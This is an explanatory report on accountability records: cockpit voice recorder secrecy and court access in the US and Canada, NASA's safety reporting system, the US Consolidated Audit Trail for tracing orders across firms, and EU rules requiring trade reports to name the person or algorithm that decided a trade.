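Someone suing after a crash would normally use discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from others. Section 1154 of the same title of the U.S. Code blocks discovery of cockpit audio unless a judge listens to it in private and finds that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial and that the audio is necessary for one. The judge must then restrict use of the recording to that case and access to people who need it, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. A party can obtain unpublished parts of the transcript through discovery only if the audio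 is unavailable.

Under this section, American judges consider what a fair trial needs. They do not have to estimate the effect on future investigations, as they would under ICAO's balancing test. Congress in effect made that judgment in advance when it made secrecy the default.

Section 1154 also bars any part of an NTSB report from evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages. The bar is meant to keep the investigators' conclusion about the cause from deciding who pays. Under NTSB regulations, it covers the report that the Board adopts, but litigants can still use the factual reports that its staff write. Investigators may testify about the facts they found but may not offer opinions. The statute's wording does not extend the bar to criminal trials.

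| Record | Public access in the United States | Use in a lawsuit for damages |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit audio | None from the NTSB | Only if a judge finds it necessary for a fair trial, and then under seal |
| Cockpit transcript | The parts the NTSB considers relevant | Published parts; other parts only if the audio is unavailable and a judge finds them necessary |
| Flight data | Usually published with the factual reports | Allowed |
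| Staff factual reports | Published | Allowed |
| The Board's report, including probable cause | Published | Barred |

Litigants can therefore still use most of the facts. Passengers suing over the Alaska Airlines door panel could not show a jury the NTSB's finding of probable cause, but they could use the factory photograph showing that the bolts were missing and demand Boeing's repair records. They could also question witnesses under oath and hire experts to reach their own conclusions, which might match the NTSB's.

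When the NTSB helps with another country's investigation, it must withhold its records until that country issues a final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first, unless the country agrees to an earlier release. For the Air India crash, the two years end in June 2027. The Wall Street Journal nevertheless reported an early US assessment of the cockpit recording.

### Data from ordinary flights

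Accidents are too rare to reveal most bad habits and badly designed procedures, so airlines also study routine flights. In a flight-data monitoring programme, the airline copies data from each aircraft, usually from a separate recorder that is easy to reach, and software flags unusual events such as a late descent or a hard landing. If many crews come in too steeply at one airport, the approach procedure may be at fault. ICAO requires such programmes for airliners above 27,000 kg and says they must not be punitive. In the United States they are voluntary.

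The programmes work only if pilots trust them, because the data can identify an individual's mistakes. Airlines usually remove crew names and let one trusted person, often from the pilots' union, find out who was flying and call the pilot to ask what happened. The FAA has agreed not to use data from FAA-approved programmes to punish an airline or its staff, except for crimes and deliberate acts. Another part of section 1114 bars the NTSB from disclosing safety information that companies give it voluntarily, if the information is unrelated to an accident investigation and disclosure would discourage companies from sharing it.

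In 2014, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, with its flight controls locked, killing all seven people on board. The NTSB found from stored data that the crew had skipped a full check of the controls before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. Anyone monitoring those flights could have seen the habit long before the crash.

### Reports to NASA

Flight data cannot show that a pilot misunderstood an instruction and noticed just in time. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

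The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but it asked pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving and analysing the reports. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA still pays for it.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants send NASA accounts of unsafe events. Analysts read each report and may call the reporter for more information. They remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. NASA date-stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it as proof of filing. NASA has received more than two million reports.

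The proof matters because filing also brings limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no FAA violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or violations that reveal a lack of competence. NASA leaves names in reports of accidents and crimes. It sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA.

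### Whether secrecy makes people more candid

The main argument for protecting all these records is that people would be less open without protection. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) warns that investigators may stop receiving voluntarily provided information if others use it for purposes other than safety. Pilots' unions similarly argue that crews will say less in the cockpit if a lawyer or manager might listen later.

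There is fairly good evidence that protecting people who file voluntary reports leads to more reporting. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and kept the reports from the press. Reports to the country's air traffic control company rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law changed confidentiality and punishment together, so it is unclear from these figures which mattered more. The same problem applies to the ASRS, because some pilots file mainly to avoid a suspension.

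Cockpit speech differs because the recorder runs whether or not the crew wants it to. There seems to be no comparable measurement of whether pilots talk less when courts can obtain recordings. Any such effect is probably small in an emergency, because pilots who need each other's help to survive are unlikely to be thinking about a lawsuit. An effect is more plausible on an ordinary flight, when a tired first officer is deciding whether to admit being tired or to question the captain's plan.

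Some lawyers argue that secrecy makes flying less safe. In January 2000 an American television programme broadcast cockpit audio from an American Airlines flight that had hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the NTSB's chairman objected, a commentary titled *NTSB Chairman Fails to Understand Why Privacy Relating to Cockpit Voice Recorder* replied that the tape showed that the crew had broken basic rules and lost track of where they were. But Colombian investigators had already published their report in 1996, so airlines did not need the broadcast to learn from the crash. Pilots are also unlikely to fear public embarrassment more than crashing.

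Privacy is a separate argument for restricting the use of cockpit recordings. *Protection of Safety Information Sources* notes that pilots may see compulsory recording at work as an intrusion that other professions do not face. A pilot can reasonably object to strangers hearing a colleague's last words, even if recording never changed what crews said.

### The Halifax landing

Canada's Supreme Court had to weigh these arguments in a case about Air Canada flight 624. Just after midnight on 29 March 2015, the plane cut through power lines and came down in snow 740 feet short of the runway at Halifax. All 133 passengers and five crew survived, but 25 people went to hospital. Passengers brought a class action for negligence against the airline, its pilots, the manufacturer Airbus, the airport and others.

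Airbus, not the passengers, asked for the cockpit recording. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which had investigated the accident, held the only copy. Airbus's lawyers argued that they needed it to establish the cause and to have a fair trial. The Board, the airline and the pilots all opposed its release. The pilots' association argued that disclosure would discourage candour, according to WeirFoulds' *Contents of Cockpit Voice Recorder Released in Class Action*. Secrecy put Airbus at a disadvantage as a defendant, because it withheld evidence that might have shifted the blame to the crew.

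Canadian law makes cockpit recordings privileged, but a judge may order release if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. The judge in Nova Scotia listened to the recording in private. He found that it would fill gaps in the pilots' evidence on points central to the cause of the accident, and ordered its release.

He relied partly on an earlier Canadian case about an Air France airliner that ran off a runway in Toronto in 2005. The judge in that case had rejected the claim that release would make crews less open. He had doubted that professional pilots would withhold critical information and endanger themselves over a possible lawsuit, and had thought the intrusion on privacy was limited. York University's *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* (2021) explains that cockpit policy usually forbids personal conversation during descent and that a judge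 can screen out irrelevant remarks. That reasoning is strongest for the last minutes of a flight and weaker for the quiet hours that a 25-hour recorder also captures.

In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the release of the recording by seven votes to two. The majority held that cockpit recordings are secret by default, and that a party who wants one must show that it is relevant, carries real weight as evidence and is necessary. A judge should consider whether the information could be obtained another way, such as from witness statements or by letting pilots refresh their memories from the safety board's report. The judge must weigh the case for release against pilots' privacy and the contribution of free conversation in the cockpit to safety.

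The two dissenting judges agreed with much of that test but thought the Nova Scotia judge had applied it badly. They said he had given weight to the irrelevant fact that the case was a class action, and had ordered release because the recording would make the evidence complete. They also thought the safety board had a right to make its arguments about the recording without the other parties present. They would have sent the case to a different judge because nobody on the Supreme Court had heard the recording.

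The dissenters' worry about completeness is serious. Almost any cockpit recording would make the evidence more complete, so a court that accepted that reason would release nearly all of them. The majority's necessity requirement guards against this only if judges apply it strictly, because pilots often forget details of a frightening landing, and in many cases that alone could make the recording seem necessary.

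The recording was released only to the parties and their lawyers, experts, consultants and insurers, according to the law firm Dentons' Commercial Litigation Blog. This restriction protects privacy more than it encourages candour. It keeps the pilots' voices off television, but it does little to reassure a pilot who fears being sued, because the lawyers can still listen.

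## How does the US Consolidated Audit Trail follow an order across firms?

Securities regulators, unlike accident investigators, collect records mainly to find out whether someone broke a rule. An order to buy shares can pass through several firms in a fraction of a second, and each firm sees only its own part. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) joins those parts into one record. Regulators required it because they had once taken months to explain a few minutes of trading.

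### The flash crash

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 when they dropped by roughly another 5% within minutes at about 2:45 p.m. Most recovered almost as quickly. The drop briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Some trades in well-known companies went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

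The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, investigated the crash and published their joint findings on 30 September, 147 days after it happened. They concluded that the fall began with a mutual fund company's automated program, which sold 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume and took no account of price.

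The futures were easier to trace because that contract traded on a single exchange. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, so regulators had to combine several kinds of record to follow them. Brokers could supply records known as "blue sheets", which gave customers' names but covered only completed trades, not orders or cancellations. In 2010 they did not include the time of a trade. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that polices brokers, ran a system that recorded orders, but it left out activity on the exchanges and did not yet cover shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Each exchange kept its own audit trail in its own format.

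Staff can merge records like these only if the records share a field, such as an order number, and often they did not. In a June letter, FINRA (2026) quotes the SEC's later conclusion that the data were not enough to "accurately or comprehensively reconstruct" the exchanges' order books for that day.

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed Rule 613, which it adopted in July 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to design and run a single audit trail together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016. Johnson's *U.S. SEC proposes added transparency for trading database*, a Reuters report from 2019, describes missed deadlines, technical problems, cybersecurity concerns and continuing industry questions about who would pay. The exchanges and FINRA declared the system complete in July 2024, just over 14 years after the SEC proposed it.

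The completed system still could not reconstruct the whole flash crash, because it does not cover futures. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the 2010 findings had not identified, with placing fake orders to push down the price of the same futures contract on the day of the crash.

### One order through two brokers and an exchange

Brokers and exchanges must report each time they receive or create an order, send it on, accept it from another firm, change it, cancel it or carry it out. The report also gives the order's terms, such as the share, the price, the quantity, whether it is a purchase or a sale, and any special instructions.

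Firms can number orders in their own way, without agreeing on a common number in advance. The CAT's plan links their records through what the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls a "daisy chain approach". Each firm's record shares an identifier with the record before it, and a central processor follows these shared identifiers from the first record to the last.

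Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 200 shares at no more than $50 each. Broker A sends the order to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange, where it meets a seller. The three firms file six reports between them. (The identifiers below are simplified.)

| Who reports | What happened | Firm's own order number | Route number | Time on that firm's clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Received order from account F-17 | A-501 | | 10:15:02.310 |
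| Broker A | Sent order to Broker B | A-501 | R-88 | 10:15:02.340 |
| Broker B | Accepted order from Broker A | B-907 | R-88 | 10:15:02.325 |
| Broker B | Sent order to the exchange | B-907 | R-42 | 10:15:02.331 |
| Exchange | Accepted order from Broker B | X-3316 | R-42 | 10:15:02.352118 |
| Exchange | Bought 200 shares at $50.00 | X-3316 | | 10:15:02.352164 |

A-501 connects the customer's order to the message that Broker A sent. That message included the route number R-88, so Broker B can report it too, which connects the two brokers. B-907 links what Broker B received to what it sent, and R-42 links Broker B to the exchange. The processor gives all six reports a single CAT order number. In practice it also compares the date, the stock and the codes of the two firms, because another pair of brokers may have used R-88 on the same day.

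Neither broker had to know where the order would end up. Broker A has no record of the exchange, and the exchange has no record of the customer. In the dental payment case, the payments company's log also had no record of the practice, but no identifier was passed along with the task, so nobody could join the logs afterwards.

The CAT also has to link a customer's accounts at different brokers. Each broker gives every account its own lasting identifier, F-17 in this example. The CAT then generates a customer identifier, the CCID, which stays the same across brokers and which brokers never see. If the buyer were also selling the same shares through Broker C, a regulator could see from the CCID that one person was on both sides.

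### Clocks, deadlines and corrections

In the table, Broker B's timestamp for accepting the order is 15 milliseconds earlier than Broker A's timestamp for sending it. Both firms may still be within the rules. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the official time kept by the US standards institute, NIST, so two compliant clocks can differ by as much as 100 milliseconds. Exchanges must stay within 100 microseconds, a limit 500 times stricter. For orders entered by hand, one-second accuracy is enough.

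This is why the CAT joins firms' records by identifier rather than by time. The looser limit also restricts what an investigator can prove. The exact sequence of events at one exchange is usually clear, but if two brokers' clocks put their actions 30 milliseconds apart, an investigator cannot tell from the records who acted first.

Firms report in bulk after the trading day and then have time to correct mistakes. Under the SEC's timetable, both brokers and the exchange must report the example order, placed on a Tuesday, by 8 a.m. New York time on Wednesday. The processor tells them about any errors by noon that day. Regulators can see the raw data by 8 a.m. on Thursday, and firms must send corrections by 8 a.m. on Friday. The corrected and linked version reaches regulators by 8 a.m. on the following Wednesday, six trading days after the order.

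Regulators therefore cannot use the CAT to follow a crash as it happens. They use its reports for investigations and routine surveillance, and the exchanges rely on their own systems to halt trading in an emergency.

Some firms' records arrive or change after the processor has linked the rest of an order's history, so it has to redo the linking. To save money, the exchanges and FINRA have suggested a shorter schedule in which brokers would get error notices only twice, about a day apart. Brokers could still send later corrections, but nobody would tell them whether the corrections had worked. Industry groups replied that this would make the data less accurate.

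### Where two reports are better than one

The sender and the receiver both report every handover, so much of the work is done twice. Trading firms have urged the SEC to stop collecting brokers' reports of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges, because the exchanges report the same events. In April 2026, the SEC asked whether reporting from only one side would be noticeably less accurate.

When one broker routes an order to another, the sender's report helps expose a missing report from the receiver. If Broker B forgot to report, or wanted to hide its part, Broker A's report would still name Broker B as the destination of R-88, and the processor would flag a route with no matching acceptance. If only receivers reported, the customer's order would seem to stop at Broker A. The sender's report is less needed when the receiver is an exchange, because exchanges are fewer, report automatically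 and have little reason to conceal an order. Even then, only the sender's report would reveal an order that never arrived.

Two reports also help only if each firm bases its report on what it sent or received. According to the release, the brokers' trade association SIFMA and another industry group argued in 2023 that brokers' reports should come from the software that sends order messages, in the common format that trading systems already use. Many firms instead build their reports from separate downstream record-keeping systems, which adds a chance for the report to differ from the message.

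An order message does not always include every instruction that applies to the order. A broker can set up its connection to an exchange so that a standing instruction, such as "do not send this elsewhere", applies to every order sent through it. The instruction does not appear in the messages, and brokers often have no record of it. In January 2026 the SEC stopped requiring senders to report these settings, although the receiving firm still must. The SEC judged that having both reports was not worth an expensive industry-wide project.

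The most serious break in the chain occurs inside firms. A broker may combine many customers' orders into one large order for the market. If the system that holds the customers' orders has no direct link to the system that trades, nobody can automatically trace the large order back to those customers in the CAT. The SEC has excused such firms from reporting the link until January 2028 while the industry looks for a solution. It has also exempted spoken quotes on exchange trading floors from reporting until July 2030.

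### What order records show about manipulation

FINRA says it mainly uses the data to look for manipulation, insider trading and front-running (trading ahead of a large order that one knows is coming), to check whether brokers got their customers the best available price, and to decide which firms to examine and what to ask them for. The SEC also lists market-wide reconstructions and economic research as uses.

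FINRA says the CAT has "undoubtedly" strengthened the detection of fraud. Its view carries weight because it ran the old order system and knows its faults, but one of its subsidiaries operates the CAT under contract. The SEC's point is narrower and easier to check. Blue sheets record only completed trades, so they cannot show orders that were placed and then withdrawn, and some manipulation consists almost entirely of such orders.

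In spoofing, a well-known type of market manipulation, a trader places orders that he means to cancel. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply might enter large orders to sell. Other traders see them, expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. The spoofer then buys and cancels the large orders before anyone can accept them. The CAT records each of these steps, even when he uses different brokers, because a customer identifier called the CCID links his accounts.

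The record cannot show what a trader intended in placing an order. Honest dealers also cancel most of their orders, because they withdraw and replace their quotes whenever prices move. An investigator has to infer intent from a pattern of orders or find evidence of it elsewhere.

The first American criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, used both kinds of evidence. Michael Coscia had traded futures with a program that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. On one exchange, traders filled about 36% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. That gap was suggestive, but the jury also heard from the man who wrote the program. He testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys, and that the software cancelled them after a set time or as soon as someone began to fill them. The jury convicted Coscia, and an appeals court upheld the verdict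 in 2017. An order database would not have contained the programmer's testimony or the program's design.

Order records have a similar limit in cases about leaked information. CNA reports that the SEC cited CAT data in a case over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. These records can show that an account repeatedly traded just before a big investor did, but investigators need messages, phone records or witnesses to establish that someone tipped off the account's owner. CAT reports also don't include a firm's reasons for choosing a trade, although European regulators require firms to name the person or algorithm that made the decision.

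### Who may search the database

Regulatory staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges can search the CAT, but only for their oversight duties. The plan requires controls on each user, including roles that limit what they can see, a second proof of identity at login, and monitoring and logging to detect misuse. Because exchanges compete with one another, it also requires barriers that keep their commercial staff out. An exchange may still use data for other purposes if it reported that data itself.

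Brokers supply much of the data but cannot search it. Investors who are suing a broker cannot search it either, because the SEC interprets the rules as barring private litigants from the data. The rules have no exception like the one that lets a US judge release cockpit audio for a fair trial. Investors can still ask a court to make the broker hand over its own records, but they cannot see the linked records that show where their order went next.

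In April 2026, the SEC asked the public what would stop "a bad actor at the Commission" or an exchange from using the CAT to monitor someone out of personal, competitive or political hostility. It also asked for ideas about audits and about software that might spot misuse. Access logs help identify such misuse afterwards if somebody checks them.

### The end of personal-data reporting

Under the original plan, the CAT would hold customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and Social Security numbers. Critics objected that the government was requiring a single database of what Americans own and trade, which would collect data without suspicion of wrongdoing and attract hackers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, argued that the database violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

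Whether the CAT is legal remains an open question. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect customers' interest in the records their bank keeps about them, which favours the SEC. But in 2018 the Court required police to get a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location, even though a phone company held them. Critics of the CAT can argue that years of trading records are similarly revealing. A Texas lawsuit challenging the SEC's authority to create the CAT was on hold for much of 2026.

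The SEC has meanwhile removed most of the disputed data. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers for individuals. In February 2025 it excused firms from sending names, addresses and birth years for Americans. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the deletion of personal data already in the CAT.

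The CCID survived because brokers can take part in creating it without sending out the Social Security number. The broker converts the number into a code and sends that code to an isolated database, which converts it again to produce the CCID. The first conversion alone would offer limited protection if outsiders knew the method, because a computer could convert all billion possible nine-digit numbers and look for a match. The second conversion and the separation of the two databases make that much harder for someone who sees only the CCIDs. The system works less well for foreigners, who may use different identity documents with different brokers and so receive several CCIDs.

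A regulator who finds a suspicious pattern now has to use the CCID to find the customer's account identifiers at each broker, then ask each broker for the name behind them. The electronic blue sheets are poorly suited to this because they contain neither the CCID nor the account identifiers. An industry group also told the SEC that a single blue-sheet reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of Social Security numbers in readable form. Taking names out of the CAT protects people from having them exposed in one large database, but it sends regulators back to an older system that may be less secure.

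SIFMA (2026) wants the SEC to replace blue sheets for shares and listed options with a secure system for requesting the identity behind specific accounts. The SEC has said that such a system could eventually make blue sheets unnecessary, and in early 2026 FINRA was studying how to build one. Regulators would have the trading history in one place, and brokers would keep the names until a regulator had a reason to ask for them.

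The exchanges and FINRA also raised the idea of abolishing the CCID to save money. In July 2025, the New York Stock Exchange had told the SEC that its exchanges needed the CCID for their regulatory work. Industry groups warned that, without it, regulators would send brokers many more requests for information.

### What the CAT costs

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget its owners approved for 2025 was more than $248 million.

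Trading grew much faster than the SEC had predicted. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, and in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events. If the two counts are comparable, volume was more than ten times the forecast and cost was about four and a half times the forecast, so each record cost less than half what the plan implied. Much of the growth came from options. Options dealers constantly update their quotes on a huge number of contracts, and the number of quotes on a typical day rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

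Volume was only one cause of the costs. FINRA blames many of them on design choices in Rule 613 and the SEC's interpretations of it. The system has also used computing power to convert firms' various formats.

The SEC and the owners have since cut costs by loosening the requirements. The 2025 budget fell in stages to about $188 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. SEC chairman Paul Atkins says the changes have cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million from a peak of nearly $250 million, which would put them below $150 million.

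Some of the savings come from a change that now lets the owners delete CAT data after three years, and options dealers' quotes after six months. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a case about trading four years ago may have to rely on the records that individual brokers still hold. Brokers must keep some of those records for six years, but investigators would have to collect them from each broker and match them, as they did before the CAT existed.

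### The fight over who pays

The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT through a company, and each has one vote in running it. FINRA counted 28 votes in June 2026, and important decisions need 19 of them. Four exchange groups, each under common ownership, hold 21 votes, and two of those groups can be enough to block a decision. FINRA has one vote, although it oversees the more than 40% of share trading done off exchanges. Brokers have no vote, only seats on an advisory committee.

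The brokers' exclusion mattered because the owners wanted brokers to pay for the audit trail. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that split the cost for each trade equally among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. But the exchanges and FINRA could pass their third on to the brokers, so brokers could end up paying the whole bill. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the plan in court.

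In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court struck down that funding order. It held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges and FINRA pass on their entire share of the costs, and that the agency had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The ruling left the CAT in place but without its source of funding, so its owners kept it running on reserves they had already collected under the cancelled plan. Citadel also objected to this use of the reserves.

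The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026. The three-way split remains, but the exchanges and FINRA may not add a new fee that passes their share directly to members. They can still recover it by raising other fees, subject to SEC oversight. The plan's opponents went back to the Eleventh Circuit within days.

FINRA saw a broader problem behind these disputes. The SEC decides what the CAT must collect but does not pay for it, while the exchanges and FINRA share control but do not agree on what they want. FINRA asked the SEC to take over running and paying for the system, which would give the agency a reason to consider whether each requirement is worth the money. *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release*, from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, makes the same proposal on funding.

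### The SEC's proposal to take control

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and adopt a new Rule 17a-26, under which brokers, exchanges and FINRA would report directly to the SEC or to a contractor of its choice. The SEC (2026) says firms would report "substantially the same information" as they do now. The agency intends to buy the existing system and keep it running, according to the law firm Katten, so brokers could probably keep their current formats and orders would still be linked.

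The proposal would extend certain clock rules, which today apply only to brokers, to the exchanges and FINRA. It would replace the current limits on error rates with requirements that firms correct mistakes in data they have already reported, keep written procedures for doing so, and review those procedures at least once a year. A new opening passage would state that only authorised regulatory staff may use the data, and only for regulatory purposes.

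Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. The SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which would likely pass them on to brokers and then to investors. The main change would be in who decides what data to collect, since the SEC would have to defend the cost to Congress each year. Congress could also end the CAT by refusing to fund it. CNA notes that Project 2025, a conservative policy programme to which Atkins contributed, had called for abolishing the system.

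The proposal raises a surveillance concern because it puts the whole database under the direct control of the SEC, which uses it to bring cases. SEC staff can already search all of it, so they would not gain much information, but they would no longer share control with outside owners who had their own reasons to limit what the system collects.

The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* suggested that such changes were unlikely before late 2027. The current funding plan lets the CAT bill brokers only until 31 March 2028.

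## How do EU trade reports name who or what decided?

Unlike the CAT, the European Union's reports of completed trades show who or what inside a firm chose the trade. For each trade, the firm must identify the person or computer algorithm that decided to buy or sell, and the one that decided how to carry it out.

The requirement comes from the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) and its companion regulation, MiFIR, which have applied since January 2018. The UK copied both into its own law when it left the EU, so British firms still file nearly the same reports with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator. Numbered regulatory technical standards (RTS) set out the details.

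### Who reports, and to whom

Article 26 of MiFIR requires an investment firm to report each trade it executes in any instrument that trades on an EU market, and in many derivatives whose value depends on one. This includes trades it made privately. The firm must report to its national regulator as quickly as possible, and by the close of the next working day at the latest, according to *Article 26 Obligation to report transactions* from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators.

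The regulator responsible for the instrument's most liquid market must also receive a copy of the report. If a Paris broker buys shares in a German carmaker, for example, the French regulator sends the report to the German one through a network that ESMA runs.

Regulators collect these reports mainly to detect market abuse, such as insider dealing and price manipulation. After a takeover announcement, an investigator can search for everyone who bought the target's shares in the preceding days and see which accounts gained and who made the trading decisions for those accounts.

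When investment firms act on both sides of a trade, each files its own report. If the trade took place on an exchange, both firms include a code assigned by the exchange so that a regulator can pair the reports. Firms often get even this code wrong. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) gives a matching rate of 83% in a sample from the second quarter of 2025 and 87% a year later.

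### A report with an algorithm in it

RTS 22, the standard for the report's contents, lists 65 fields. Only a few identify the people, firms and programs involved.

In an invented example, a private bank in Frankfurt manages Anna Weber's savings under a discretionary mandate, so the bank can buy and sell without asking her. The bank's portfolio software selects 400 shares in a manufacturer. Jonas Bauer, a trader at the bank, chooses when and where to buy them and places the order on an exchange by hand.

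| Field | What it identifies | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firm that executed the trade | The bank's company code |
| 7 | Buyer | DE19700412ANNA#WEBER |
| 12 | Who decided on the buyer's behalf | The bank's company code |
| 16 | Seller | The clearing house's company code |
| 57 | Person or algorithm behind the investment decision | PORTSEL07 |
| 59 | Person or algorithm behind the execution | DE19850923JONASBAUER |

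The company codes are Legal Entity Identifiers, which have 20 characters and stay the same in every report worldwide. Ms Weber's code combines her nationality, her date of birth and the first five letters of each name, with a # added where a name is too short. Other countries use an existing number instead, such as the British National Insurance number. The clearing house appears as the seller because the exchange matched the order anonymously and the clearing house is the counterparty to both buyer and seller.

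Field 12 shows that the bank decided for Ms Weber, and field 57 identifies the person or algorithm inside the bank that made the decision. If she had picked the shares herself, the bank would leave field 57 empty. Under the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, which reproduces Article 8 of RTS 22, a firm fills in field 57 only when it trades for itself or under a discretionary mandate.

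Article 8 also requires a name like PORTSEL07 to be unique to one set of code or one trading strategy, whatever markets the algorithm trades in. The firm must use the name consistently and can never give it to a different algorithm. A regulator can therefore retrieve every trade that PORTSEL07 chose, for any of the bank's clients, and look for patterns that would not be visible in any single account.

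The program's name doesn't describe how the program works, and another bank that bought the same software would give it a different name. A person's code stays the same when they change employers, so a regulator could still follow Mr Bauer's decisions if he moved to a competitor, but can't follow the software from one bank to another this way.

*RTS 22* (2016) explains in its introduction that persons or algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse". A program cannot be fined or imprisoned, so in practice the identifier gives an investigator a starting point for finding the people who built the algorithm, approved it or left it running. None of the four logs in the dental payment case had such an identifier.

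### One decision, several decision-makers

Field 57 holds a single identifier. If several people in a firm make an investment decision together, Article 8 requires the firm to name the one with primary responsibility. The firm must choose that person by criteria set in advance, so it cannot pick whoever is most convenient after a trade starts to look suspicious.

Suppose the Frankfurt bank had made its decision in three steps. PORTSEL07 ranked 500 shares and recommended the top 20. A five-person investment committee removed six. Mr Bauer then picked the manufacturer from the remaining 14 and decided how much to buy, when and where.

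The bank cannot enter the committee, because the field takes a person or an algorithm. It could have a written rule that makes the committee's chair responsible for any purchase the committee must approve. It could instead name whoever made the last choice that could have stopped the trade, which would be Mr Bauer. A bank that regards its human reviewers as a check on the software might name PORTSEL07, since the purchase would not have come up without it. All three criteria are defensible, but each would produce a different entry for the same purchase.

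Article 8's rule on primary responsibility covers investment decisions made by more than one person, but does not mention decisions made by a person and an algorithm together. Article 9, which covers execution, does mention that combination. It requires the firm to determine which of them is primarily responsible, using criteria fixed beforehand, as Article 8 does for people. A firm could sensibly apply the same method to investment decisions made by a person and an algorithm.

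The rule makes a firm's entries consistent, which helps a regulator search thousands of trades, but the entries are weaker evidence about any single trade. A regulator who sees PORTSEL07 in field 57 cannot tell that five people reviewed the software's recommendations, or that a sixth person chose which to follow. The regulator would have to ask for the criteria, the committee's minutes and the software's output to find that out. A firm could also choose criteria that always keep its senior staff from being named, and its entries would still look consistent.

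### Decisions made outside the reporting firm

Each firm reports what happened inside it, so a decision made elsewhere is harder to see. Some clients send orders straight to an exchange through their broker's connection, which is called direct electronic access. Nobody at the broker chose how to execute the trade, so the broker enters NORE in field 59, a general code for execution decisions made outside the firm. The UK's new rules introduce a separate code, DEAU, for direct access. A regulator will see from it why the broker has nobody to name, but not who the client's trader was.

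A report can also omit the original decision-maker when one firm passes an order to another. MiFIR lets the firm that receives an order report on behalf of both, but only if the sender supplies the client's details and identifies its own decision-maker. The UK version of the standard in FCA (2019) lists the identifier of the person or algorithm behind the investment decision "within the transmitting firm" among the items to pass on. Otherwise, each firm files its own report. The receiving firm names the sender as its client, and the sender names the investor. The two reports share no order number like the CAT's, so a regulator has to match them by firm, time, price and quantity.

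Only 138 firms acted as receiving firms under the arrangement in the UK in 2025, down from 164 the year before. The FCA is cutting the details a sender must provide from ten to four, although most firms that responded to its consultation still thought the scheme unworkable. They did not want to share clients' personal data with trading partners or answer for someone else's mistakes. The scheme remains optional. The FCA acknowledged that splitting responsibility for the data between sender and receiver works better in theory than in practice, but considered it unfair to make either firm responsible for everything.

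A New York fund that trades on a European exchange may have no duty to report under MiFIR, so the exchange has to report for it. ESMA's 2016 guidelines require the exchange to report everything the fund would have reported, including the decision-makers, according to Better Regulation's *Reporting by a Trading Venue of a transaction executed through its systems* (2016). But the exchange doesn't supervise the fund's traders and depends on the fund for their details.

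The FCA found that these entries were prone to errors and that collecting personal data might be keeping foreign firms out of UK markets. From April 2028, a British exchange reporting for such a firm will enter NPEX if a human made the decision, without identifying the person. It must still identify any algorithm that made the decision. The FCA will ask the firm or a foreign regulator for a person's name when it needs one. That may work for a cooperative firm in New York, but identifying someone takes longer if their country does not help.

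### The records behind the report

Like blue sheets, transaction reports leave out orders that never became trades. MiFIR separately requires trading venues to keep details of every order sent through their systems for at least five years. RTS 24 specifies those details, which include new orders, changes and cancellations, with the identifiers for the investment and execution decisions. An investigator can therefore find an algorithm's withdrawn orders as well as its trades, but must request the records from each venue, because the EU has no single database of orders.

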